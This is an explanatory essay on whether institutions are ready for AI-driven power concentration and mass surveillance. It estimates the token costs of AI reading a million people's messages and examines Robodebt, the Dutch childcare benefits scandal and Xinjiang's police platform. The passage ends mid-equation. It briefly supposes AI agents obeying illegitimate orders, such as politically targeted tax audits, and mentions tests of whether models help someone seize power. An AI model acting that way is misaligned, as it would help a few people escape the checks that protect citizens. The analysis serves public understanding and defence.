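# AI, concentrated power and surveillance: are governments ready to manage the risks?

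## The argument that institutions are not ready for powerful AI

Power concentration is a shift that lets one actor or a small group get its way over the resistance of most other people. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a shift inside a government or a company because it can do work that rulers and executives have so far needed other people to do. That work includes surveillance, such as reading messages, tracking movements and identifying opponents. Some researchers, and some people who run or work at AI companies, think that most countries' laws, public bodies and official practices are not ready for this. They also expect the pursuit of profit and power to distort how people use the technology.

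The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to read, summarise and write. Companies now also sell them as "agents", which carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Powerful AI" usually means something stronger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei uses the phrase for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies at once. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he has a stake in the subject.

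### What the terms mean

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), by the researchers Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, adapts its definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, including when others resist. Both power and its concentration come in degrees. A one-party state, for example, concentrates power more than a monopoly does. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for something much worse, which has three parts.

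First, AI has to help an actor acquire power. The actor may have better models than anyone else, or more of the hardware that runs them. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. Or the actor may add AI to an advantage it already has, such as a security service. Next, the actor has to use that power to disempower a majority of people politically, economically, by force, or by controlling what they can find out. Finally, the new order has to become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

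Stead and Hobbs think entrenchment could happen in several ways, two of which matter most here. The first is "unitary leadership". Heads of state have always needed generals, spy chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might lead a coup, but loyal AI systems could do their jobs. The second is "human redundancy". Ordinary people have had a stake in their societies partly because somebody needed their labour, military service and cooperation with the law, and automation could remove each of those needs.

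Serious harm is possible without all three parts. For example, a government can persecute a minority for a year and then lose an election. The third part, entrenchment, is also nearly impossible to observe while it is happening, because only time shows whether it can be reversed. Real cases are therefore mostly evidence about the first two parts, and claims about entrenchment are forecasts.

Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information about whole populations instead of named suspects. A check is any person, body, rule or practical obstacle that can stop or correct a use of power, such as a judge, a clerk who leaks information or a budget that runs out. Institutional capacity is the staff, knowledge, access, legal authority and independence a public body needs to do its job. Institutional culture is the habits and expectations that decide what officials question, report, refuse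 or let pass. A public body can have the capacity to do its job but a culture that discourages staff from doing it. For example, an audit office may have every legal power it needs, but its staff may have learned that asking questions ends careers.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and watching people has cost labour.
2. AI reduces both needs.
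3. Those who control AI have motives of profit and power to use it in this way.
4. Laws and habits that grew up around the old costs change slowly.

If all four claims are true, there will be a period when a small group can use AI in ways that no existing check prevents. The argument doesn't establish how long that period will last or whether anyone will take advantage of it.

There is good historical evidence for the first premise. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to its archive, BStU. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, adds in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, went through several purges to ensure its staff were loyal. A staff as large as the Stasi's is some check on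 a government, because anyone in it can leak, stall or refuse. Amodei similarly argues that autocracies in general need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

The need for human helpers is a weak check on surveillance, though, since the Stasi did find its 280,000 people. Helpers cost money, have inside knowledge and sometimes desert, but this does not reliably protect anyone.

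The labour that surveillance requires has also limited how much of it governments can do. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent cost about $50 an hour and that following someone covertly took a team of about five, for a total of $250 an hour. At that rate, 28 days of round-the-clock surveillance would cost $168,000, which no police force would spend on most suspects.

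Sometimes the work required more people than governments could hire. In 2017, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery estimated that manually examining the commercial satellite images expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts (Breaking Defense, 2017).

### Fewer helpers

Barak illustrates the second premise with the US tax agency. If AI agents replaced its workforce, the agency's leaders could open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, and no employee would leak the list. Training the agents to behave well might not help much. An agent ordered to audit one person may have no way of knowing that the person was chosen for political reasons, whereas a human auditor can read the news after work and see the pattern. This scenario doesn't require Amodei's "powerful AI", since Barak thinks current models are already close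 to being able to perform many of the agency's functions.

The same holds for enterprises of every kind. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who assembles a human workforce that large has to persuade its members that the project is good, or at least tolerable, but an AI workforce would remove that need.

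### What it costs to read a million people's messages

The cost of watching is easier to calculate than the value of a loyal bureaucracy. Take a million people who each send 50 messages a day. Language models process text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. If a message has 30 tokens, roughly twenty words, then:

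- 1,000,000 people × 50 messages × 30 tokens = 1.5 billion tokens a day
- 1,500 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $150 a day

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page currently lists the ten-cent price for text going into the company's cheapest model, with half off for work submitted in batches. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the small models from OpenAI and Meta cost the same, so a buyer whom one company turned away could go to another. Output costs five times as much per token, but a 20-token note on each person would add only $10 a day. If the model also wrote out 500 tokens of reasoning about each person, that would add $250, more than the reading itself. Using one of the strongest models instead, at the $8 per million tokens that Willison gives for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, would raise the reading bill to $12,000.

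If people did the same job at five seconds a message, 50 million messages would take about 69,400 hours, or some 8,700 eight-hour shifts, every day. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, wages would come to about $3.5 million a day, roughly 23,000 times the price of the cheap model. Clerks paid a fifth of that rate would still cost thousands of times as much as the model. For location tracking, Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy once it is about ten times cheaper than the old one.

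This calculation leaves out several difficulties. Someone first has to obtain the messages, by law, purchase, theft or pressure on a phone company, and strong encryption can make that very hard. A model that wrongly flags one person in a thousand produces 1,000 false suspects a day from this population, and if real suspects are rare, the false ones will far outnumber them. Those errors are a serious problem for a government that wants to convict the guilty, but may matter little to one that mainly wants to frighten people. Acting on the results still takes police, prosecutors and prisons.

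Bankston and Soltani also left the cost of reviewing the data out of their calculations. In 2014 that cost still protected people, because GPS trackers and phones had made information cheap to collect, but a person had to go through it. Language models have now made that review cheap, at least for text. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical, but with AI it no longer is (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026).

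Cheaper labour might not favour the powerful. Barak thinks AI can scale oversight just as it can scale surveillance, and an auditor could have a model read a ministry's files for the same $150. 80,000 Hours lists several ways power could stay spread out: competition may keep good models available to everyone, a leading developer's advantage may not last, and AI may make government more transparent. Amodei answers that defences only work with AI of comparable strength, which most citizens would not have. None of them doubts that AI cuts the labour, but they disagree about who will have the best models and who will have access to the files.

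### Who might misuse it, and why

Amodei ranks the possible abusers of AI by severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that officials might get round those safeguards. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres come third, because their governments could seize those datacentres. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

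Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to put AI companies on the list while running one, and his position is also a reason for some caution about the order. He ranks his own industry last, and the measure he thinks may matter most, refusing to sell chips to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he also says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for companies like his, which he probably wouldn't have volunteered if he wanted them to escape attention. The ranking is an informed opinion based more on judgement than measurement.

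Amodei writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, a "glittering prize" that makes it very hard for anyone to impose restraints. AI datacentres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the finances of large technology companies to the political fortunes of the government. He thinks this is already making companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government hostile to regulating AI.

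80,000 Hours observes that almost everyone also has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful today, since a rival might be the one who gains it. A general who fears being replaced, for example, has a selfish reason to defend the constitution. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the third premise is enough for anyone to seize a state, by any route. It is much less reassuring about smaller abuses, which don't threaten anyone powerful.

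### Cultural lag

The last premise dates to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture change at different speeds. Machines and materials change first, and the laws, customs and institutions adapted to them follow later, often after years of "maladjustment", a delay he called "cultural lag".

Ogburn's fullest example was industrial accidents. By 1913, machinery was killing around 25,000 American workers a year. Injured workers traditionally had to sue their employers, and an Illinois commission found that only 53% of those who received compensation got it within two years. Germany had had a scheme that paid injured workers almost automatically since 1884, but American states didn't copy it in any number until the 1910s, and ignorance was not the reason. Ogburn attributed the delay to habit, attachment to familiar institutions, and the fact that one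 group needed the change while society as a whole had to make it. The last reason applies fairly well to surveillance, because the people under suspicion seldom write the law.

The recent form of this argument comes from Amodei, who doubts whether our social and political systems have the "maturity" to wield AI. In his best example, he argues that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public, although some people conclude that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches already rules out domestic mass surveillance. This mattered little when nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but with AI a government could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Bader, too, told The Hill that the law "hasn't caught up to that reality".

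The concept needs careful handling. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why it stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, records that critics attacked it as subjective. The criticism is understandable, because anyone who wants a new law can describe its absence as a lag. Ogburn himself warned that a proposed reform does not prove that a lag exists, and that a lag's start and end are often hard to date. A fair use of the idea has to name the technical change, the rule that stopped fitting and a rule that would fit better. *Jones* also provides some evidence against the premise, because five of the nine justices were ready to say that long-term tracking of a car invades privacy even on public roads. The law was adjusting to a fall in the cost of tracking, though without a clear rule for the next technology.

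### What would count as evidence

The first premise, that human helpers act as a check on harmful policies, can be tested against cases where officials, judges or auditors were in a position to stop one. The premise gains some support if they did. If they processed the policy for years instead, the premise is weaker than it sounds, and AI would remove less of a safeguard than people fear. Automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands is a useful test because the technology was simple and the officials were still in place.

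The second premise is more likely to be true if AI lets agencies watch or punish far more people without a matching increase in staff, including staff to check the AI's mistakes, and if AI models obey illegitimate orders. China has used AI surveillance on a large scale, and researchers have tested whether models refuse to help someone take power.

Motives are harder to see than actions, so the best evidence on the third premise comes from cases where restraint meant giving something up. Anthropic, for example, objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and lost a government contract in the resulting dispute with the Pentagon. Commercial pressure inside AI companies produces less visible cases. A company that gives up revenue to keep a limit is evidence against the premise, while one that drops the limit when a competitor does is evidence for it.

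The fourth depends on how long it takes to get from a known problem to a working remedy. American agencies' purchases of personal data are a test of whether old privacy rules still bind officials who can buy what they once needed a warrant to get. Government testing of AI models in the United States, Britain and the European Union is a test of whether states can build new capacity as fast as the technology develops, without building so much that they become the danger. Scandals alone would make every institution look slow, so evidence that some keep up is best sought in Estonia and Taiwan, which have made public access and participation part of digital government.

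## Automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that couldn't show they owed it. In the same decade, the Dutch tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often for whole years, over small mistakes or groundless suspicions of fraud. Neither government had anything like the powerful AI that Amodei describes. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple division to calculate debts. The Dutch authority used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, but its repayment rule was harsh enough to ruin people even without computers.

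Australia and the Netherlands are rich democracies with independent courts, ombudsmen and a free press, and ordinary civil servants ran both schemes. That they did not stop these unjust policies suggests that civil servants cannot be relied on to do so, even in countries with such safeguards.

### How Robodebt made debts

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence. Her report sets out the process, which went roughly like this:

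1. The Department of Human Services obtained a person's earnings for the year from the tax office, as employers had reported them.
2. A computer compared that figure with the earnings the person had declared to the department.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If they didn't reply, couldn't prove otherwise or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread it evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
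5. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department recorded a debt, could add a 10% penalty, and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The fourth step was the unlawful one, because Australian law ties benefits to what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Take someone who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when they lawfully claim benefits. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. They truthfully declared zero while on benefits, so on paper they now seem to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose, in round numbers, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Then:

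- (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 "overpaid" per fortnight
- A$450 × 13 fortnights = A$5,850
- A$5,850 + 10% penalty = A$6,435

The true debt is zero. Averaging would have given the right answer for somebody who earned a steady wage all year, but steady earners are not the people who most often need benefits. The researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

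The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and investigated only about 20,000 cases a year, those most likely to involve real overpayments. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the department dropped most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, roughly fifty times the old rate.

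Many people had little chance of answering the letters. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but they now had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in trials in 2015, so officials could have predicted that most people would get an averaged debt by default. By late January 2017, this had happened to 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, according to the Royal Commission.

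The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

The Australian government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest compensation. It collected around A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), by the law professor Terry Carney, gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight although she had agreed to a payment plan (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026). Beach (2026) also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

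### What Australian officials knew

The government had good legal advice before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, stressed that the law required calculations to use actual fortnightly income and doubted that averaging complied with it. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and claimed that the calculation would not change and that the plan needed no new law. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that officials expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

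The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the legal problem had gone away. Legislation would have changed, years later, the terms on which people had received their benefits, and some members of parliament would certainly have opposed it. Leaving averaging out of the proposal let the government avoid that argument.

By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and Australia's main welfare charity body had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. Holmes thinks the scheme should have ended or changed drastically at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the people who complained. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. This is a small example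 of how a government can use personal files to silence people, even without AI.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services handed over a new in-house opinion that supported averaging without citing any legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for older advice, senior officials supplied the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not address whether the scheme was legal, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

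Several members of the tribunal that hears appeals against welfare decisions ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated those applicants' debts but didn't appeal, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal could have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal. The first-level decisions weren't published, so later applicants didn't know about them. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. Officials never asked for a final version, and Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes that they did not urgently pass the draft on to the department that was raising the debts.

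Holmes wrote that there was "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her conclusion that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading but "chose to stay silent".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later took a narrower view. It examined six people whom Holmes had referred to it and cleared four of them, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, concludes that the other two, former officials Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during the drafting of the 2015 proposal, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of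 them to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The two bodies asked different questions, and an official can fail badly in their duty without being corrupt.

Officials' silence was mostly due to pressure from above and lack of time, rather than corruption. Morrison had announced that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials understood that he wanted savings. The Royal Commission describes this pressure passing down the hierarchy. Some staff did speak up. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. A colleague shared her reservations but felt there was too little time to hold the proposal back.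 Other public servants told the inquiry that they had felt silenced, and some left.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that human helpers restrain their rulers. Many people helped run the scheme and several knew of the problem, but it lasted more than four years. Automation also removed a protection that did not depend on officials' courage. Under the old process, a compliance officer who phoned an employer would find out that somebody had stopped work in June, whatever the officer thought of the minister.

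### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit towards the cost of formal childcare, according to the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. In 2013, amid public anger over Bulgarian gangs who had defrauded the benefits system, the tax authority introduced a risk classification model to decide which applications to check.

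The model was a self-learning algorithm that adjusted its scoring as it processed more data. It used facts about each applicant to score how likely the application was to be wrong, and officials manually reviewed applications with high scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) established that not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score. A non-citizen could therefore be investigated when a Dutch citizen with the same income, childcare and paperwork was not.

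Amnesty International's Dutch-language *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important part of the affair. Human investigators caused much of the harm. They pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider, and they also used nationality in their investigations. Nextens reported that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after the authority cut off benefits for half of its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin.

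The repayment rule made investigations disastrous for parents. The benefit covered most of the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority treated them as ineligible for any benefit that year. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the benefit was €10,000 and the parents could show receipts for only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, they had to repay the full €10,000 because they were €500 short. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans.

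One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a demand for more than €100,000. She told the journalist Melissa Heikkila that the ordeal took nine years of her life and contributed to depression and burnout. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for recognition as victims, and the government had accepted around 40,000 of them.

Dutch officials were also warned. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and the public didn't hear of it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families from the same group. For years the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It reversed its position in October 2019 and acknowledged two years later that it had kept to the strict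 reading for too long.

In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself. Parliament had written the law and demanded toughness on fraud. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year. According to Computable, the tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014 but continued to keep and use them.

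### Why people went along with the scores

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This casts some doubt on a common explanation for such failures, "automation bias", which is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. In one of the experiments, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. A later group of civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had just made them more cautious.

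An experiment like this gives participants time and nothing to lose, so it can't rule out deference in a busy office. But the two scandals suggest a different problem, in which agencies left their staff little means of challenging the automated results. Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications saw the score but not the reasons for it. Australian compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Putting a human "in the loop" does little good if the agency has removed the information or authority that person needs to catch an error.

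Outsiders also deferred, though more to institutions than to computers. The Australian Ombudsman accepted the department's business rules as accurate, and everyone who cited the Ombudsman's report then relied on that acceptance. Dutch judges followed the tax authority's reading of the law, and each new judgment made that reading harder to question.

### How the errors came to an end

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
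|---|---|---|
| First warning | Late 2014: government lawyers doubt that averaging is legal | 2016: a childminding agency discovers the nationality records; 2017: a tax authority lawyer and the National Ombudsman object |
| First ruling | Early 2017: a tribunal cancels individual debts; November 2019: the Federal Court declares that averaging can't prove a debt | October 2019: the Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing rule |
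| Halt | 19 November 2019: the minister ends debts based on averaging alone | October 2019: the rule falls with that ruling |
| Redress | 2020: refunds; 2021: A$112 million settlement; 2026: up to A$475 million more in compensation | From December 2020: at least €30,000 for each recognised parent, with claims for larger losses still open in 2025 |

Democratic institutions arguably worked in the end. Two welfare recipients took the Australian government to the Federal Court in 2019, and the prospect of losing made it seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who confirmed that averaging couldn't establish a debt. In the Netherlands, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents and a few stubborn members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. Both governments paid money back. A new Australian government set up the Royal Commission,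 and the Dutch cabinet fell. The Stasi's victims could not have expected such scrutiny or redress while it was in power.

The SyRI case is even better evidence for this view. SyRI was a separate Dutch system that let agencies combine records on taxes, benefits, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The government didn't appeal. These claimants didn't need to find anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged, because the secrecy was itself part of their case.

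However, Robodebt and the benefits scandal were stopped late, and largely through luck. Australia took five years to halt Robodebt after the first legal warning, even though the advice was correct and the question was simple. The people affected also had advantages that victims of other automated systems may lack. They knew from their debts that something had happened to them, and they could take those debts to a tribunal or a reporter. Parents at one childminding agency could also compare letters.

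Access to documents mattered just as much. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Australian settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported his remark that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a "stuff-up", one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. They showed enough about what officials had known for the claimants to reopen the settlement and allege deliberate or reckless abuse of office. Murphy's view may have been reasonable on the evidence he had, but Beach wrote in 2026 that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017.

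Both readings are true, but the second is more worrying for AI surveillance. An agency can use a model to read a million people's messages and put a few thousand of them on a watchlist without having to tell any of them. Someone who fails a security check or never gets a government job may not know there is a decision to contest. There may also be less evidence of how decisions were made. Robodebt left emails and legal opinions because people had to persuade one another, but an agency that gives the work to AI agents may leave far fewer such records unless the law requires logs. Systems like Estonia's, which let citizens see who has looked at their data, would partly make up for these problems.

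Carney also points out that Robodebt ended because it was unlawful. He asks what would happen to a legal scheme with all the same flaws, or to one that used a large language model instead of simple averaging. He doubts that either would have ended without a change of government under the rules in force before the Royal Commission.

### Compensation and new rules

The Australian government began refunding the unlawful debts in 2020 and paid out about A$112 million under the first settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for costs. People who made repayments on debts based solely on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750, and others can take A$1,000 if they show a loss. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a larger payment. The court expects the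 last of those payments in July 2028, more than 13 years after Morrison signed the briefing. On Carney's figures, debts repaid or written off plus compensation come to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the original package was meant to save.

Holding individuals accountable took nearly as long. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate Robodebt, and reversed that decision only after its inspector found that its head's conflict of interest had compromised it, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

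Some of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations have become law or practice. For example, Australian officials now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The recommendations that dealt most directly with automation have made less progress. Holmes proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The framework would require plain explanations, a route to review, and algorithms open to independent experts. The government was still developing its framework in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill in September, which would let humans override automated decisions and create a public register of the systems, but the government was unlikely to support it, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

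Australian agencies have meanwhile kept automating decisions. The information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that decides how much home support elderly people qualify for. Human assessors collect the information, but iTnews reports that they could not override the result, even when someone whose health had worsened was given less support than before. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had yet to pass it.

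The Netherlands has done more about transparency. It opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating oversight of them. Compensation has been slow, partly because the state has had to work out what each family lost over a decade or more. Risk profiling has also continued. In May 2026, more than five years after a cabinet resigned over the same problem, a commission urged the authorities to halt data-driven fraud profiling because it could discriminate, NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reported. Even after the Dutch scandal, agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and these seem to flag some groups far more than others, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

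## AI surveillance in China

People harmed by Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal waited years for redress, but they could turn to courts, reporters and opposition politicians. In China, the Communist Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. The police don't have to tell any other agency whom they watch, and hardly anyone outside the party can make them stop. China is also one of the two leading countries in AI, so it is probably the best real example of how a capable state uses surveillance when few people can refuse to cooperate.

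### The Xinjiang police platform

From late 2016, the Chinese government held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps in Xinjiang, a region in the northwest. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help decide whom to investigate. The most detailed account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officers to the platform, and a Berlin security company took its code apart. Surveillance led to police action in five steps:

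1. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded where people went. The platform also drew on data about electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials collected the rest in person, from height and blood type to religious practice.
2. The platform linked these records to each person's national identity number, so an officer could look someone up by name, address or utility account.
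3. Software flagged anything it treated as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, using too much electricity, or leaving one's home district without permission.
4. The platform sent the case to an officer's phone as a "mission". The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched their phone, and reported whether they seemed suspicious.
5. The authorities detained some of these people and restricted the movements of others, with checkpoints to enforce the restrictions.

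Suppose a woman drives her brother's car through a checkpoint. The car isn't registered to her, so the platform flags her for an officer to investigate. On her phone, the officer finds WhatsApp, one of 51 internet tools listed as suspicious. She has committed no crime, but she now has a police file that records both the car and the app as grounds for suspicion.

None of this took sophisticated AI. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple "if A, then B" rules, though Human Rights Watch had no password for the central system and couldn't see how it made every decision. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) likewise concludes that advanced cameras fed a crude set of rules. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of the platform wrongly labelled some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.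 Australia's Robodebt was equally crude, but people given false debts could at least appeal to a tribunal.

The platform also needed a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people in their homes, and one official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities detained those they considered disloyal. Xinjiang is more evidence that the need for human helpers is a weak check on power, especially when software monitors the helpers too.

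Human Rights Watch thinks many, perhaps all, of these practices broke Chinese law. Cultural lag doesn't explain this well, because the laws existed but nobody could make the police obey them.

### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

The app shows what police collected, but not whether surveillance kept people off the streets. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested this for facial recognition across China. The four economists combined three sets of records:

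- 9,267 protests, demands and threats that appeared in news reports between 2014 and 2020
- almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial recognition companies
- the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies registered with the government, and their export deals

Comparing cities directly would be misleading because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The cities with the most facial recognition could therefore have the most protests even if the technology worked well. The economists avoided this problem by using the weather. Rain or thunder can affect whether a protest happens but has no obvious connection to what police plan to buy. The economists took 18 weather measures for each area, noted whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations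 that best predicted local unrest.

Police responded to unrest by buying AI. When unrest in an area was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of AI in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The effect was nearly twice as large when counting only unrest that could be predicted from the weather, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest began.

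The economists then looked at whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate was:

effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police stock of facial recognition

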